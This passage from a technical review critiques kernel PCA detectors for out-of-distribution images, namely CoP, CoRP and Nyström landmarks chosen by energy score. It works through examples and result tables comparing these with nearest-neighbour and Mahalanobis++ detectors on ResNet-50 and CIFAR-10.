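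A full comparison would also search over γ and the number of components together, with the same number of trials for raw and scaled activations. For raw ResNet-50 activations, γ might range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The researchers would choose the settings on separate OOD images and report them. They would also report the spread of kernel values and the share of tied scores, which would reveal a vanishing kernel. A smaller run with an exact Gram matrix and Hoffmann's error formula could separate the kernel's performance from that of its approximation.

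### Other kernel detectors

Results from close relatives of kernel PCA need the same checks. For instance, a one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training data and scores a new input by a weighted sum of its kernel values with some of the training points. With a Gaussian kernel and a γ that is far too large, that sum is practically zero for every new input. A poor result on raw activations would be just as ambiguous unless the researchers had tuned γ for those activations.

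Fang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to look for kernels suited to the activations of already trained networks. They cite one related detector, a kernel machine that Tonin and colleagues published in 2021. It also flags inputs by reconstruction error, but it trains its networks from scratch as part of an autoencoder. The activations can therefore adapt to the detector during training, so its results would not show how a standard kernel performs on an existing classifier's activations.

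## What changes when activations are first scaled to unit length?

Fang and colleagues found kernels that work on activations by starting from an effective detector, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour search, which scales every activation vector to unit length before comparing vectors. On ResNet-50, this scaling accounts for most of kernel PCA's improvement over ordinary PCA, and adding a Gaussian kernel accounts for the rest.

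### Taking apart the nearest-neighbour detector

The detector's score is the distance from a new image to its k-th closest training image. Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure to choose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-1K.

The detector fails without scaling. On a ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues trained with a contrastive loss, its average FPR95 is 38.47% with scaling, which they report as an improvement of 61.05%. Whether they mean percentage points or a relative reduction, the FPR95 without scaling must have been about 99%, which is worse than chance. They attribute this to in-distribution activations being longer than OOD ones, since long vectors can lie far apart even when they point the same way. For example, (10, 1) and (20, 2) have the same direction but are about ten units apart.

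If u and u′ both have length one, then

‖u − u′‖² = 2 − 2 u·u′,

and u·u′ is the cosine of the angle between them. The nearest training image is therefore the one with the largest cosine. Fang and colleagues noticed that the scaling step is itself a feature map, Φ(z) = z/‖z‖, and that its kernel is this cosine:

k(z, z′) = z·z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖).

They then reasoned that if distances between scaled vectors separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a kernel built on those distances should help PCA do the same. This led them to the cosine-Gaussian kernel,

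k(z, z′) = exp(−γ ‖z/‖z‖ − z′/‖z′‖‖²).

Two activation vectors with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2 after scaling, so with γ = 5 their Gaussian kernel value is 0.37.

### CoP and CoRP, step by step

CoP, short for a cosine map followed by PCA, works as follows.

1. Run the training images through the network and divide each activation vector by its length.
2. Fit ordinary PCA to the scaled vectors, keeping enough directions to reach a chosen explained-variance ratio.
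3. Scale a new image's activation vector in the same way, and flag the image if its reconstruction error is above the threshold.

CoRP adds one step straight after each scaling. Before seeing any data, it draws M random vectors ωᵢ, whose coordinates are normally distributed with variance 2γ, and M random offsets uᵢ between 0 and 2π. It then replaces each scaled vector with the M numbers

√(2/M) · cos(ωᵢ·z/‖z‖ + uᵢ).

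These are the random Fourier features. Training images and new images go through the same M functions. Fang and colleagues set M to twice the number of activations for ResNet-50 (4,096) and four times the number for the CIFAR-10 network (2,048).

### Dividing before the fit or after it

With ordinary PCA, the normal vector (10, 1) had an error of 1 and the OOD vector (2, 0.8) had an error of 0.8, although the OOD vector should have the larger error. Scaling to unit length turns them into (0.995, 0.100) and (0.928, 0.371). Their distances from the first axis become 0.10 and 0.37, so the OOD vector has the larger error.

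Guan and colleagues fit PCA to raw activations and divide the error by length afterwards. This gives the same two numbers in the example, but only because the example has no centring and uses the same subspace for both methods. With centring, length still affects Guan and colleagues' score. Suppose the training mean is (6, 2) and the subspace runs along the first axis. The vectors (6, 2) and (12, 4) point the same way, but their raw errors are 0 and 2, which become 0 and 0.16 after division by length. CoP maps both vectors to the same point, so they always get the same score.

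Scaling also changes the subspace that PCA finds. Before centring, doubling the length of a training vector quadruples its contribution to the matrix that PCA analyses, so images with long activation vectors have the most influence on the fit. If images of one class differ mainly in length, ordinary PCA may use one of its components to represent that difference. After scaling, every training image has the same weight.

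In practice, it seems to matter little whether the division comes before or after the fit. Fang and colleagues combined both kinds of error with four other detectors' scores on ResNet-50. Dividing first gave a lower FPR95 with three of the four, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and a higher one with the fourth, by 1.1 points. (These are combined scores, so the other detector may mask part of the difference.)

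### What the Gaussian kernel adds

CoP, which uses the cosine kernel, works directly on the scaled vectors and so preserves the distances between them exactly. The Gaussian kernel maps two scaled vectors a distance d apart to points whose squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−γd²), which keeps the order of distances but compresses the large ones. Fang and colleagues justify the Gaussian kernel by saying that it preserves the distances between scaled vectors, but this cannot explain an advantage over the cosine kernel.

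The longer paper by Fang and colleagues adds a two-dimensional plot of activations that roughly preserves the distances between them. The CIFAR-10 images are more concentrated in this plot after scaling. This is evidence for scaling, but not for applying a Gaussian kernel to the scaled activations.

A more likely advantage is that the Gaussian kernel makes similarity local. Suppose that a network has two familiar classes, whose scaled activations sit at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and that we keep the one available component. For both kernels, the squared error is then

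e² = 1.5 − k₁ − k₂ − (k₁ − k₂)²/2,

where k₁ and k₂ are the new input's kernel values with the two classes. (For the Gaussian kernel this ignores the tiny kernel value between the classes, which is 0.00005 at γ = 5.) The table compares a slightly unusual member of the first class with two unfamiliar inputs.

| New input, after scaling | Cosine error | Cosine-Gaussian error, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 11° from its class: (0.98, 0, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.59 |
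| Halfway between the classes: (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| A new direction: (0, 0, 1) | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The halfway input belongs to neither class, but with the cosine kernel its error is only 1.5 times that of the familiar input, because a flat subspace that passes through two classes also passes near mixtures of them. The Gaussian kernel raises the ratio to 2 because the halfway input is not close to either class. It has no such advantage for the input in a new direction, which the cosine kernel already separates very clearly.

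### Results on ResNet-50

The next table gives percentages for a ResNet-50 with standard training on ImageNet-1K. All kernels except the plain cosine use random feature maps.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 95.46 | 97.98 | 97.99 | 46.22 | 84.41 | 57.46 |
| Cosine (CoP) | 67.25 | 75.53 | 82.48 | 8.33 | 58.40 | 83.86 |
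| Cosine-Gaussian (CoRP) | 50.07 | 62.56 | 72.76 | 9.02 | 48.60 | 87.53 |
| Cosine-Laplacian | 76.18 | 77.54 | 84.47 | 11.97 | 62.54 | 80.60 |
| Cosine-polynomial | 54.10 | 75.97 | 82.82 | 59.15 | 68.01 | 77.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.00 | 68.82 | 76.28 | 11.77 | 53.97 | 85.01 |

CoRP's FPR95 is about 36 points lower than that of ordinary PCA. Scaling alone gives 26 of those points, and adding the Gaussian kernel gives the other 10. For AUROC, scaling gives 26 of the 30 points gained. Both splits add scaling first, so they credit it with everything it achieves on its own. We cannot calculate the split with the kernel added first, because the published test of a Gaussian kernel on raw activations probably used an unsuitable γ.

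More than a third of the FPR95 gain from scaling comes from Textures, the set on which ordinary PCA already worked. On the other three sets, CoP still accepts between 67% and 82% of OOD images. The Gaussian kernel lowers FPR95 by 10 to 17 points on those three sets and raises it slightly on Textures. We would expect this pattern if the activations of texture images mostly point in new directions while those of plants and scenes resemble mixtures of known classes, but nobody has checked this.

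CoP alone is not a strong detector. Its average FPR95 is nearly equal to the energy score's 58.41% and more than four points worse than the nearest-neighbour detector's. Scaling makes PCA usable, but the Gaussian kernel is needed to outperform the method from which Fang and colleagues derived their approach.

### Laplacian and polynomial kernels on scaled activations

Scaling also greatly lowers the FPR95s of the Laplacian and polynomial kernels, which were about 95% and 97% on raw activations with the same random maps, but both kernels do worse than CoP. Fang and colleagues conclude that sums of absolute differences and inner products separate the two groups less well than straight-line distance.

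This explanation doesn't work for the polynomial kernel. The inner product of two unit-length vectors is 1 minus half their squared distance, so on scaled activations the polynomial kernel depends only on straight-line distance, just as the Gaussian does. The random compression used to approximate the kernel is a more likely cause. The cosine-polynomial kernel beats CoP by 13 points on iNaturalist and nearly matches it on SUN and Places, so its poor average comes entirely from Textures. The polynomial kernel on raw activations also lost its ability to detect textures under this compression. With the Nyström map instead, the cosine-polynomial kernel's average FPR95 is 58.42%, almost the same as CoP's.

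The Laplacian result may reflect the choice of γ. Suppose two scaled vectors each have 1,024 equal nonzero activations, with no active unit in common. The squared distance between them is 2, but the absolute differences between their entries add up to 64. With γ = 1, the Gaussian kernel value is 0.14 and the Laplacian value is about 10⁻²⁸. A fair comparison would need a much smaller γ for the Laplacian kernel, and Fang and colleagues do not report a separate one.

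### CIFAR-10 and contrastive training

Fang and colleagues also tested CoP and CoRP on networks trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls activations of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The table gives average FPR95 in percent.

| Network and training | Nearest neighbours | CoP | CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, standard | 53.97 | 58.40 | 48.60 |
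| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, contrastive | 38.47 | 35.47 | 32.11 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard | 30.77 | 37.78 | 27.34 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, contrastive | 11.07 | 10.06 | 7.35 |

CoP performs worse than nearest neighbours on both networks with standard training. On CIFAR-10, its seven-point deficit comes from two of the five OOD sets. It accepts about twice as many iSUN scenes as in-distribution as nearest neighbours do, and 74.11% of Places365 images compared with 50.90%, but fewer than half as many house-number images. A single flat subspace seems to suit some kinds of unfamiliar image and not others, while nearest-neighbour distance gives more even results.

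With contrastive training, CoP beats nearest neighbours on both datasets, and the Gaussian kernel's advantage over the plain cosine falls from about ten points to about three. Contrastive training compares images by direction, so it may already arrange the classes in a way that a flat subspace can capture. Contrastive training also helps more than any change of kernel. On ImageNet, it lowers CoP's FPR95 by 23 points, while replacing CoP with CoRP on the standard network lowers FPR95 by 10.

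CoRP beats nearest neighbours in all four rows, though its lead on standard CIFAR-10 would fall from 3.4 points to 1.8 if we used the 29.15% that Sun and colleagues report for their own detector. They also found that searching a random 1% of ImageNet's training images works about as well as searching them all (54.32% against 54.68%), so their detector doesn't need to search all 1.28 million vectors.

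### A kernel or a normalisation?

Scaling activations to unit length is the feature map of the cosine kernel, so CoP, which runs PCA on the scaled activations, is formally a kernel method. But one could invent it without having heard of kernels. If most of CoP's performance comes from the scaling, then scaling should help other detectors too.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) scales all activations to unit length before computing the Mahalanobis score and changes nothing else. The score implicitly treats each class as a Gaussian, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets, the scaling lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped on 41 of the 44 networks.

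Müller and Hein's diagnosis resembles the one for PCA. In high dimension, vectors drawn from a Gaussian cloud should all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2-B, a network with 1,024 activations, the lengths vary far more, both within and between classes, so one covariance matrix cannot fit every class. OOD images with short activation vectors get small distances, so the detector accepts them. Detection got worse when Müller and Hein shortened OOD vectors and improved when they lengthened them.

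Scaling lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on the hand-checked NINCO images from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also helped with synthetic images such as plain black squares, which tend to produce short vectors. On this network, the Mahalanobis score failed 10 of 17 tests with such images before scaling and none after. A test counts as failed if the score accepts at least 10% of its images.

So normalisation is useful outside kernel PCA too, but results also depend heavily on what the detector does after scaling. The nearest-neighbour detector also scales its activations, yet it averaged 48.9% on the same 44 networks, 14 points worse than Mahalanobis++.

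Fang and colleagues' longer paper compares Mahalanobis++ with CoRP. CoRP has a lower FPR95 on the contrastive ResNet-50 (32.11%, against 45.02% for Mahalanobis++) but a higher one on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (51.25% against 40.28%). The Gaussian kernel is thus one good way to use scaled activations, but not reliably the best.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scales and centres activations as CoP does, but uses no Gaussian kernel. It fits two flat subspaces, one to the training data and one to a set of example outliers, and scores an input by the difference between its two squared reconstruction errors. The method retrains the network along with the subspaces, so the activations can adapt until flat subspaces are enough. Its results therefore do not show that the Gaussian kernel is unnecessary on a fixed network.

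### Activation length as evidence

The main objection to scaling is that it discards the length of the activation vector. An input with activations (2, 0.2) is a fifth as long as the normal vector (10, 1) but points in the same direction, so CoP and CoRP must give the two inputs the same score. On ResNet-50, Guan and colleagues found that OOD activations tend to be shorter than familiar ones, so a short vector is itself a reason to suspect that an input is OOD.

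Other detectors also treat the length of the activation vector separately from its direction. Apart from a constant, each logit is the product of the activation vector's length, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. The detector DML separates the cosine from the length and recombines them. In Fang and colleagues' comparison on the standard ResNet-50, DML has an FPR95 of 54.74%, compared with 61.16% for the largest logit without this separation. Müller and Hein also mention methods that train a network on scaled activations and then use the length before scaling as the OOD score.

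But length is not dependable evidence that an input is OOD. Müller and Hein show that OOD activations are not shorter in every network, contrary to some earlier work. When familiar classes differ greatly in average length, a short vector may belong to a class with short vectors. However, scaling made the Mahalanobis score worse on three of their networks. Two are vision transformers whose lengths were already well behaved. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50, where FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, which could mean that length was useful there. This result is weak evidence about CoP, because Fang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that was trained differently. The energy score's FPR95 is 58.41% on their network and 95.9% on the one Müller and Hein tested.

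One reply to the objection is to remove length from the reconstruction error and bring it back through another score. The energy score suits this because, ignoring bias terms, doubling an activation vector doubles every logit. Fang and colleagues followed Guan and colleagues in multiplying 1 minus the reconstruction error by the other score. The table gives average FPR95 on ResNet-50. BATS, like ReAct, clips unusual activations before computing a score.

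| Other score | Alone | With PCA error divided by length | With CoP | With CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.95 | 62.71 | 62.28 | 54.46 |
| Energy | 58.41 | 49.50 | 47.02 | 32.65 |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 18.66 | 19.73 | 17.68 |
| BATS | 44.01 | 33.23 | 30.29 | 24.41 |

CoRP alone has an FPR95 of 48.60%, and combining it with energy lowers that by another 16 points. The two scores complement each other, but we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from length, because the logits also contain information about the classes. A simple test would be to multiply (1 − CoRP's error) by the activation length alone.

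The Gaussian kernel also looks more valuable in this table than before, since with energy CoRP beats CoP by 14 points instead of 10. Part of this could be due to weighting, because the factor in a product that varies more in proportion to its size has more influence on the ranking, and the errors of CoP and CoRP are on different scales. A fairer comparison would adjust the weight of each error separately. With ReAct, the differences almost vanish, and CoP does slightly worse than the PCA error that Guan and colleagues divide by length after the fit. CoP also does worse than the divided PCA error on MobileNet, at 39.30% compared with 36.75%.

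Nearest-neighbour detection gains just as much from the energy score. NNGuide is a variant that weights the stored training vectors by their energy and multiplies the result by the new input's energy. Its FPR95 on ResNet-50 is 34.39%, compared with 53.97% for the original detector. CoRP leads nearest neighbours by 5.4 points when both use only scaled activations, and by 1.7 points when both also use energy.

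## How is the kernel approximated for a million training images, and does that change the detector?

Exact kernel PCA on ImageNet-1K would need a Gram matrix with about 1.6 trillion entries, and the work of finding its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of training images. In CoRP, Fang and colleagues therefore approximate the cosine-Gaussian kernel with a feature map that has a few thousand coordinates, then run ordinary PCA on those. With 4,096 coordinates, this takes roughly 100,000 times fewer operations than the exact method.

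Their longer paper compares two such maps on the standard ResNet-50. The average FPR95 is 48.60% with random Fourier features (the CoRP figure given earlier) and 38.15% with a Nyström approximation. The evidence suggests that the Nyström map's lower rate is not due to a closer approximation of the kernel.

### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, introduced random Fourier features to speed up kernel methods on large datasets. The method relies on Bochner's theorem, which applies to kernels that depend only on the difference Δ = z − z′ between two points. A continuous kernel of this kind is valid, meaning that it is the inner product of some feature map, exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a finite positive measure over frequency vectors ω. If the kernel equals 1 at Δ = 0, as the Gaussian does, the measure is a probability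 distribution, and

k(Δ) = average of cos(ω·Δ) over random ω.

A kernel value is therefore an average, which we can estimate by sampling. For the Gaussian kernel, ω must have a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance 2γI. Then ω·Δ is normal with mean zero and variance 2γ‖Δ‖². The average cosine of a mean-zero normal variable with variance v is exp(−v/2), so the average here is exp(−γ‖Δ‖²), which is the Gaussian kernel.

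Fang and colleagues write this distribution as N(0, √(2γ)I) in both papers. That is correct if √(2γ) is the standard deviation, but the second entry in this notation is usually the covariance. If √(2γ)I were the covariance, γ = 5 would produce the kernel exp(−1.58d²) for two points at distance d, instead of exp(−5d²). Someone who tuned γ by its results might never notice the difference, but could not reuse the tuned value in a Nyström map, which computes the kernel directly.

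CoRP's random functions also contain an offset u, drawn evenly between 0 and 2π. For one function, the product of the two mapped values is

2 cos(ω·z + u) cos(ω·z′ + u) = cos(ω·(z − z′)) + cos(ω·(z + z′) + 2u).

The first term averages to the kernel and the second to zero, so averaging over M functions gives the kernel value plus a random error that shrinks as M grows.

Sutherland and Schneider (2015) derived the size of this error in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*. For a Gaussian kernel value k, the variance of the estimate with M functions is (1 − k² + k⁴/2)/M, so halving the typical error takes four times as many functions. If k = 0.37, the typical error is 0.09 with 100 functions and 0.015 with the 4,096 that Fang and colleagues use for ResNet-50.

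Sutherland and Schneider also show that another version of the method is better for the Gaussian kernel. It drops the offsets and uses the sine and cosine of each ω·z as a pair of coordinates, which lowers the variance to (1 − k²)²/M. The difference is greatest at k = 1, where a point is compared with itself. With pairs, every mapped point has a length of exactly one, whereas with offsets the squared length varies by about 0.011 at M = 4,096. Some of this noise carries over into the reconstruction error, so pairs might improve CoRP slightly. They also need only half as many random vectors.

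Guarantees that cover every pair of points at once are much weaker. With 2,048 activations and γ = 5, Sutherland and Schneider's bound for the paired version would require about 20 million coordinates to keep every error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound. In experiments, CoRP works with only 4,096 functions, though the theory does not predict this.

### The Nyström map

Random Fourier features ignore the training data. The Nyström approximation instead describes each input by its kernel values with M chosen training points, the landmarks. Let k_z be the list of those values, and let U and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the landmarks' own Gram matrix. The map is

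φ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ k_z.

For example, take two landmarks with a Gaussian kernel value of 0.5 between them, leaving out the scaling to length one. Their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and the map becomes

φ(z) = ((k₁ + k₂)/√3, k₁ − k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the input's kernel values with the landmarks. The landmarks themselves go to (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), whose inner product is 0.5, exactly the right value. The midpoint between them has kernel values of 0.84 and 0.84, so it goes to (0.97, 0). Its inner product with either landmark is again exact.

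The kernel value is approximate only when neither point is a landmark. For example, a point beyond one end of the pair, as far from the nearer landmark as the landmarks are from each other, is mapped to (0.32, 0.44). Its inner product with the mapped midpoint is 0.32, but the true kernel value is 0.21.

The map projects the full mapped point Φ(z) onto the space spanned by the mapped landmarks and discards the rest. Under the Gaussian kernel, Φ(z) has length one, so the discarded part has squared length 1 − ‖φ(z)‖². This part matters for detection. Suppose the two landmarks are the whole training set and we keep one principal component. The table splits the exact squared error into the part that the Nyström coordinates contain and the part that the map discards.

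| New point | Squared error in Nyström coordinates | Discarded part | Exact squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a landmark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| One gap beyond an end | 0.29 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Far away | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |

Fang and colleagues score inputs only by their reconstruction error in Nyström coordinates. In this example, the score still ranks the four points correctly, though it includes less than half of the far point's error. If we kept both components, the score would be zero for every input, however unfamiliar, while the exact error would equal the part that the Nyström approximation discards. Adding 1 − ‖φ(z)‖² to the squared score would restore that part with almost no extra computation. The published algorithm doesn't include this term, but it would be easy to test.

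The omission also limits how far the theory of Nyström kernel PCA applies to the detector. *Gain with no Pain* (Sterge, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2019) proved that the method can match the average reconstruction error of exact kernel PCA with far fewer landmarks than training points. For n training points, the number of landmarks needed grows at a rate between (log n)² and n^θ log n, for some θ below 1, depending on the data and the sampling method. For ImageNet, (log n)² is about 200, ignoring constant factors. But this error includes the discarded part and is averaged over new inputs from the training distribution, so a map could match exact kernel PCA's error and still be poor at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

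*Kernel PCA with the Nyström method* (Hallgren, 2021) gives a confidence bound on the gap between Nyström and full kernel PCA for a specific dataset, and the bound can be computed without the full Gram matrix. It could replace Fang and colleagues' comparison with "exact" kernel PCA, whose printed formula is wrong, but it too would measure accuracy only on familiar data.

### Speed and memory

Detection takes little computation with either map. The next table gives Fang and colleagues' measurements of this computation for one new image on ResNet-50, after the network has computed its activations.

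| Detector | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, all training images | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| Random Fourier features, 4,096 functions | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |
| Nyström, 2,048 landmarks | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB |

The Nyström version is about 74 times faster than the nearest-neighbour search and needs about 250 times less storage. Fang and colleagues' first paper reported less time and storage for the same random-feature detector, 0.086 ms and 29 MiB. The 29 MiB covered only the kept directions and the mean. Adding the random vectors, which take 64 MiB at eight bytes per number, gives exactly the new total. The earlier time probably excluded computing the map.

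The comparison puts nearest neighbours at a disadvantage, because they detect about as well with a random 1% of the training images as with all of them. At the same numerical precision, 1% of the activations would take about 200 MiB, and if search time falls in proportion, a search would take about 0.16 ms. The kernel detectors would still have the lower FPR95, but would save hardly any memory or time.

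### Landmarks from uncertain training images

Landmarks are usually sampled uniformly from the training set. Fang and colleagues instead compute the energy score of every training image and take the 2,048 with the lowest energy, or 0.16% of the set. All 1,281,167 images still contribute to the mean and the principal directions, so the choice of landmarks affects only the map.

In a three-class network, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy score of 10.0, while logits of 3, 3 and 3 give 4.1. The low-energy images are therefore mostly those on which the classifier is least confident. The match isn't perfect, because logits of 10, 10 and 10 give 11.1 even though they make all three classes equally probable. Energy also tends to rise with the length of the activation vector, so selecting low-energy images probably favours those with short vectors.

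Fang and colleagues compared their scheme with uniform sampling and with the opposite scheme, which picks the images with the highest energy. The table gives FPR95 in percent on the standard ResNet-50, with average AUROC in the last column. It includes CoP and CoRP for reference.

| Feature map | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only (CoP) | 67.25 | 75.53 | 82.48 | 8.33 | 58.40 | 83.86 |
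| Random Fourier features (CoRP) | 50.07 | 62.56 | 72.76 | 9.02 | 48.60 | 87.53 |
| Nyström, uniform | 52.28 | 61.50 | 73.59 | 12.38 | 49.94 | 87.17 |
| Nyström, high-energy | 67.04 | 75.47 | 82.43 | 7.98 | 58.23 | 83.79 |
| Nyström, low-energy | 38.61 | 43.47 | 57.35 | 13.16 | 38.15 | 91.02 |

Low-energy landmarks give an FPR95 14 to 18 points lower than uniform landmarks do on plants and scenes. On Textures they give the worst result in the table, though 13.16% is still low. FPR95 on Textures worsens much more for the ResNet-50 with contrastive training, rising from 10.23% with random features to 24.49% with low-energy landmarks. The same switch lowers that network's average from 32.11% to 20.09%.

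The discarded part of the error might explain this. If texture images mostly point in directions where no familiar image points, much of their mapped length lies outside the span of the landmarks and is not included in the score. Measuring 1 − ‖φ(z)‖² on the Textures images would test this explanation.

High-energy landmarks and CoP differ by less than half a point on every set, as if the Gaussian kernel had no effect. A small γ could explain this, because it makes the kernel nearly linear on scaled activations. Any 2,048 landmarks that span the activation space would then give roughly the same detector as CoP. The ablation does not report γ for each scheme. If γ differed between schemes, that difference could account for part of the 20-point gap between high-energy and low-energy landmarks.

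### Is the coverage argument a proof?

Fang and colleagues attribute the success of low-energy landmarks to how well they cover the familiar activations. They argue that a point's reconstruction error depends on its distance to nearby landmarks, so the detector's threshold depends on the largest gap in coverage. Uniform sampling puts most landmarks where training images are dense and leaves gaps near the boundary, where the classifier is unsure. Moving landmarks there should shrink the largest gap and lower the threshold, so the detector accepts a smaller region and fewer OOD inputs.

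The paper states in Proposition 1 that moving landmarks to low-energy regions means the threshold "can be effectively suppressed". It gives an argument and an illustration, but no proof. The proposition is too imprecise to prove because it doesn't specify any conditions on the data, the kernel or the number of components.

One part of the argument is sound. Uniform sampling does leave gaps, since 2,048 random landmarks would miss about 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes entirely. The rest has several weak steps:

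- Putting every landmark in low-energy regions may open larger gaps elsewhere, because no landmark need lie near the confident images that make up most of the data.
- In practice the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so it need not depend on the worst-covered ones. If they make up less than 5% of the data, closing the gap around them may not move it.
- A lower threshold helps only if the errors of OOD inputs do not fall as well. Landmarks near the boundary could also bring the landmarks' span closer to OOD inputs.

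A deeper problem is that distance to the landmarks limits the part of the error that the Nyström map discards, which the detector doesn't use. When PCA keeps a given share of the variance, the average squared training error in Nyström coordinates is a fixed fraction of the variance that the map preserves. Landmarks that preserve more variance therefore raise this average.

This suggests instead that low-energy landmarks work by making unusual inputs detectable. Suppose two familiar classes sit at landmarks A and B, with a kernel value of 0 between them. An unfamiliar input has a kernel value of 0.1 with each, so the map gives it a squared length of 0.02 and discards the other 0.98. If we keep only the direction from A to B, the input's squared error is 0.32.

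We can also place a landmark C at a few ambiguous training images, which have a kernel value of 0.3 with A and with B, and 0.6 with the unfamiliar input. The input's squared length rises to 0.38 and its squared error to 0.68, while images at A and B still have zero error. The errors of the ambiguous images also rise, from 0.08 to 0.90, which is the opposite of what the coverage argument implies. As long as such images are rare, they need not raise the 95% threshold.

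The ablation cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that low-energy landmarks will beat high-energy ones. Reporting each scheme's largest coverage gap and its threshold relative to typical OOD errors would help, as would testing other ways of choosing landmarks. For example, Sterge and colleagues analyse sampling by leverage score, which favours training points that the others reproduce poorly and does not use the classifier's outputs. If leverage scores worked as well as energy, the benefit would come from unusual activations rather than the classifier's uncertainty.

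### A second choice of feature map

In the ablation by Fang and colleagues, switching from uniform to low-energy landmarks improves average FPR95 by almost 12 points, so the gain comes from which training images serve as landmarks. Uniform landmarks also come from the data, but their average FPR95 is 1.3 points worse than that of random features, though with half as many coordinates. The ablation therefore does not support, as a general claim, the paper's conclusion that a data-dependent approximation is better for OOD detection than a data-independent one.

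There is also a more basic reason to doubt that closer approximation explains the advantage of low-energy landmarks. If every training image were a landmark, low-energy and uniform selection would be identical, and both would reproduce the exact kernel on the training data. Random features approach the same kernel as their number grows, provided that γ is the same. The scores of 38.15%, 49.94% and 48.60% must therefore converge as landmarks and features are added, apart from whatever the Nyström score discards on new inputs. Either the exact kernel detects much better than random features and uniform landmarks do, or low-energy landmarks would lose their advantage as their number grew. In the second case, part of the detector's success would come from approximation errors that happen to help detection.

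*Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, a survey by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), discusses why a close approximation of the kernel need not lead to good predictions. Fang and colleagues write that approximation quality is no longer the main concern in this setting, and that they want landmarks that reveal the difference between familiar and unfamiliar data.

Choosing an approximation therefore means choosing a feature map again, after choosing the kernel. It also brings in the classifier's outputs, because the energy score is computed from the logits. The detector doesn't use a new input's own logits, and it still ignores the length of the input's activation vector. But it no longer relies only on activations, while the nearest-neighbour detector it is compared with still does.

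Detectors that use energy directly are a fairer comparison. On the standard ResNet-50, CoRP combined with energy (32.65%) and the nearest-neighbour variant NNGuide (34.39%) both have a lower average FPR95 than low-energy landmarks alone. With contrastive training, the landmarks have a lower average FPR95 than NNGuide (20.09% against 26.86%). The two uses of the logits may also complement each other. Combined with ReAct's version of the energy score, the low-energy Nyström detector reaches 15.26%, compared with 17.68% for CoRP.

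On CIFAR-10 the choice of map matters much less. Low-energy landmarks lower FPR95 from 27.34% to 25.73% on the network with standard training and raise it from 7.35% to 7.64% on the one with contrastive training. Fang and colleagues suggest that both approximations are about equally good on such a small dataset.

The Nyström map also changes the ranking of the other kernels on scaled activations. The table gives average FPR95 in percent on the standard ResNet-50.

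| Kernel | Random map | Nyström map |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine-polynomial | 68.01 | 58.42 |
| Cosine-Laplacian | 62.54 | 54.05 |
| Cosine-Gaussian | 48.60 | 38.15 |

With the Nyström map, the cosine-Laplacian kernel beats CoP's 58.40%, so the earlier conclusion that sums of absolute differences harm separation depended on the approximation. But on Textures, the Laplacian kernel's FPR95 rises from 11.97% to 36.37%. With the Nyström map, the polynomial kernel is within about 0.3 points of CoP on every set, which suggests that the polynomial kernel was nearly linear.

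### Sensitivity to the settings

Fang and colleagues separately varied γ, the number of coordinates, and the share of variance kept on the standard ResNet-50. They suggest that the Nyström version is more sensitive to γ because a map built from selected landmarks needs a more precisely chosen kernel.

A more specific possible reason is that the Nyström score discards part of the error. As γ grows, an input's kernel values with the landmarks shrink, so φ(z) moves towards the origin and the detector loses most of its information about the input. Random features keep the mapped length close to one whatever γ is. If this is the reason, adding the discarded part, 1 − ‖φ(z)‖², to the squared score should make the Nyström detector less sensitive to γ.

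Both maps improved with more coordinates, which Fang and colleagues attribute to convergence on the Gaussian kernel. The Nyström map with only 1,024 low-energy landmarks beat the map with 4,096 random functions. The plots cover only low-energy landmarks, so a curve for uniform landmarks would be needed to show whether the two ways of choosing landmarks converge, and at what level.

The Nyström detector also needs to keep more than 99% of the variance, while the random-feature detector needs a smaller share. If every entry takes eight bytes, the reported storage corresponds to roughly 1,200 of 2,048 directions for Nyström and 930 of 4,096 for random features.

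With more than 99% of the variance kept, the Nyström score measures only directions in which familiar images hardly vary. This fits the idea that low-energy landmarks add directions that few training images use. It also leaves little room for error, because keeping every direction would reduce all the scores to zero. Someone without OOD examples would have to set this share together with γ, to which the detector is also sensitive.

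## Can the kernel be learned instead of chosen by hand?

At the end of their first paper, Fang and colleagues suggest learning the kernel's parameters from data instead of tuning them by hand. Since the training set contains no unfamiliar inputs, the kernel has to be trained on an objective other than separating them from familiar ones, in the hope that separation follows. Researchers have tried using reconstruction accuracy, class labels, example outliers and the trained network's gradients.

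### Learning on fixed activations

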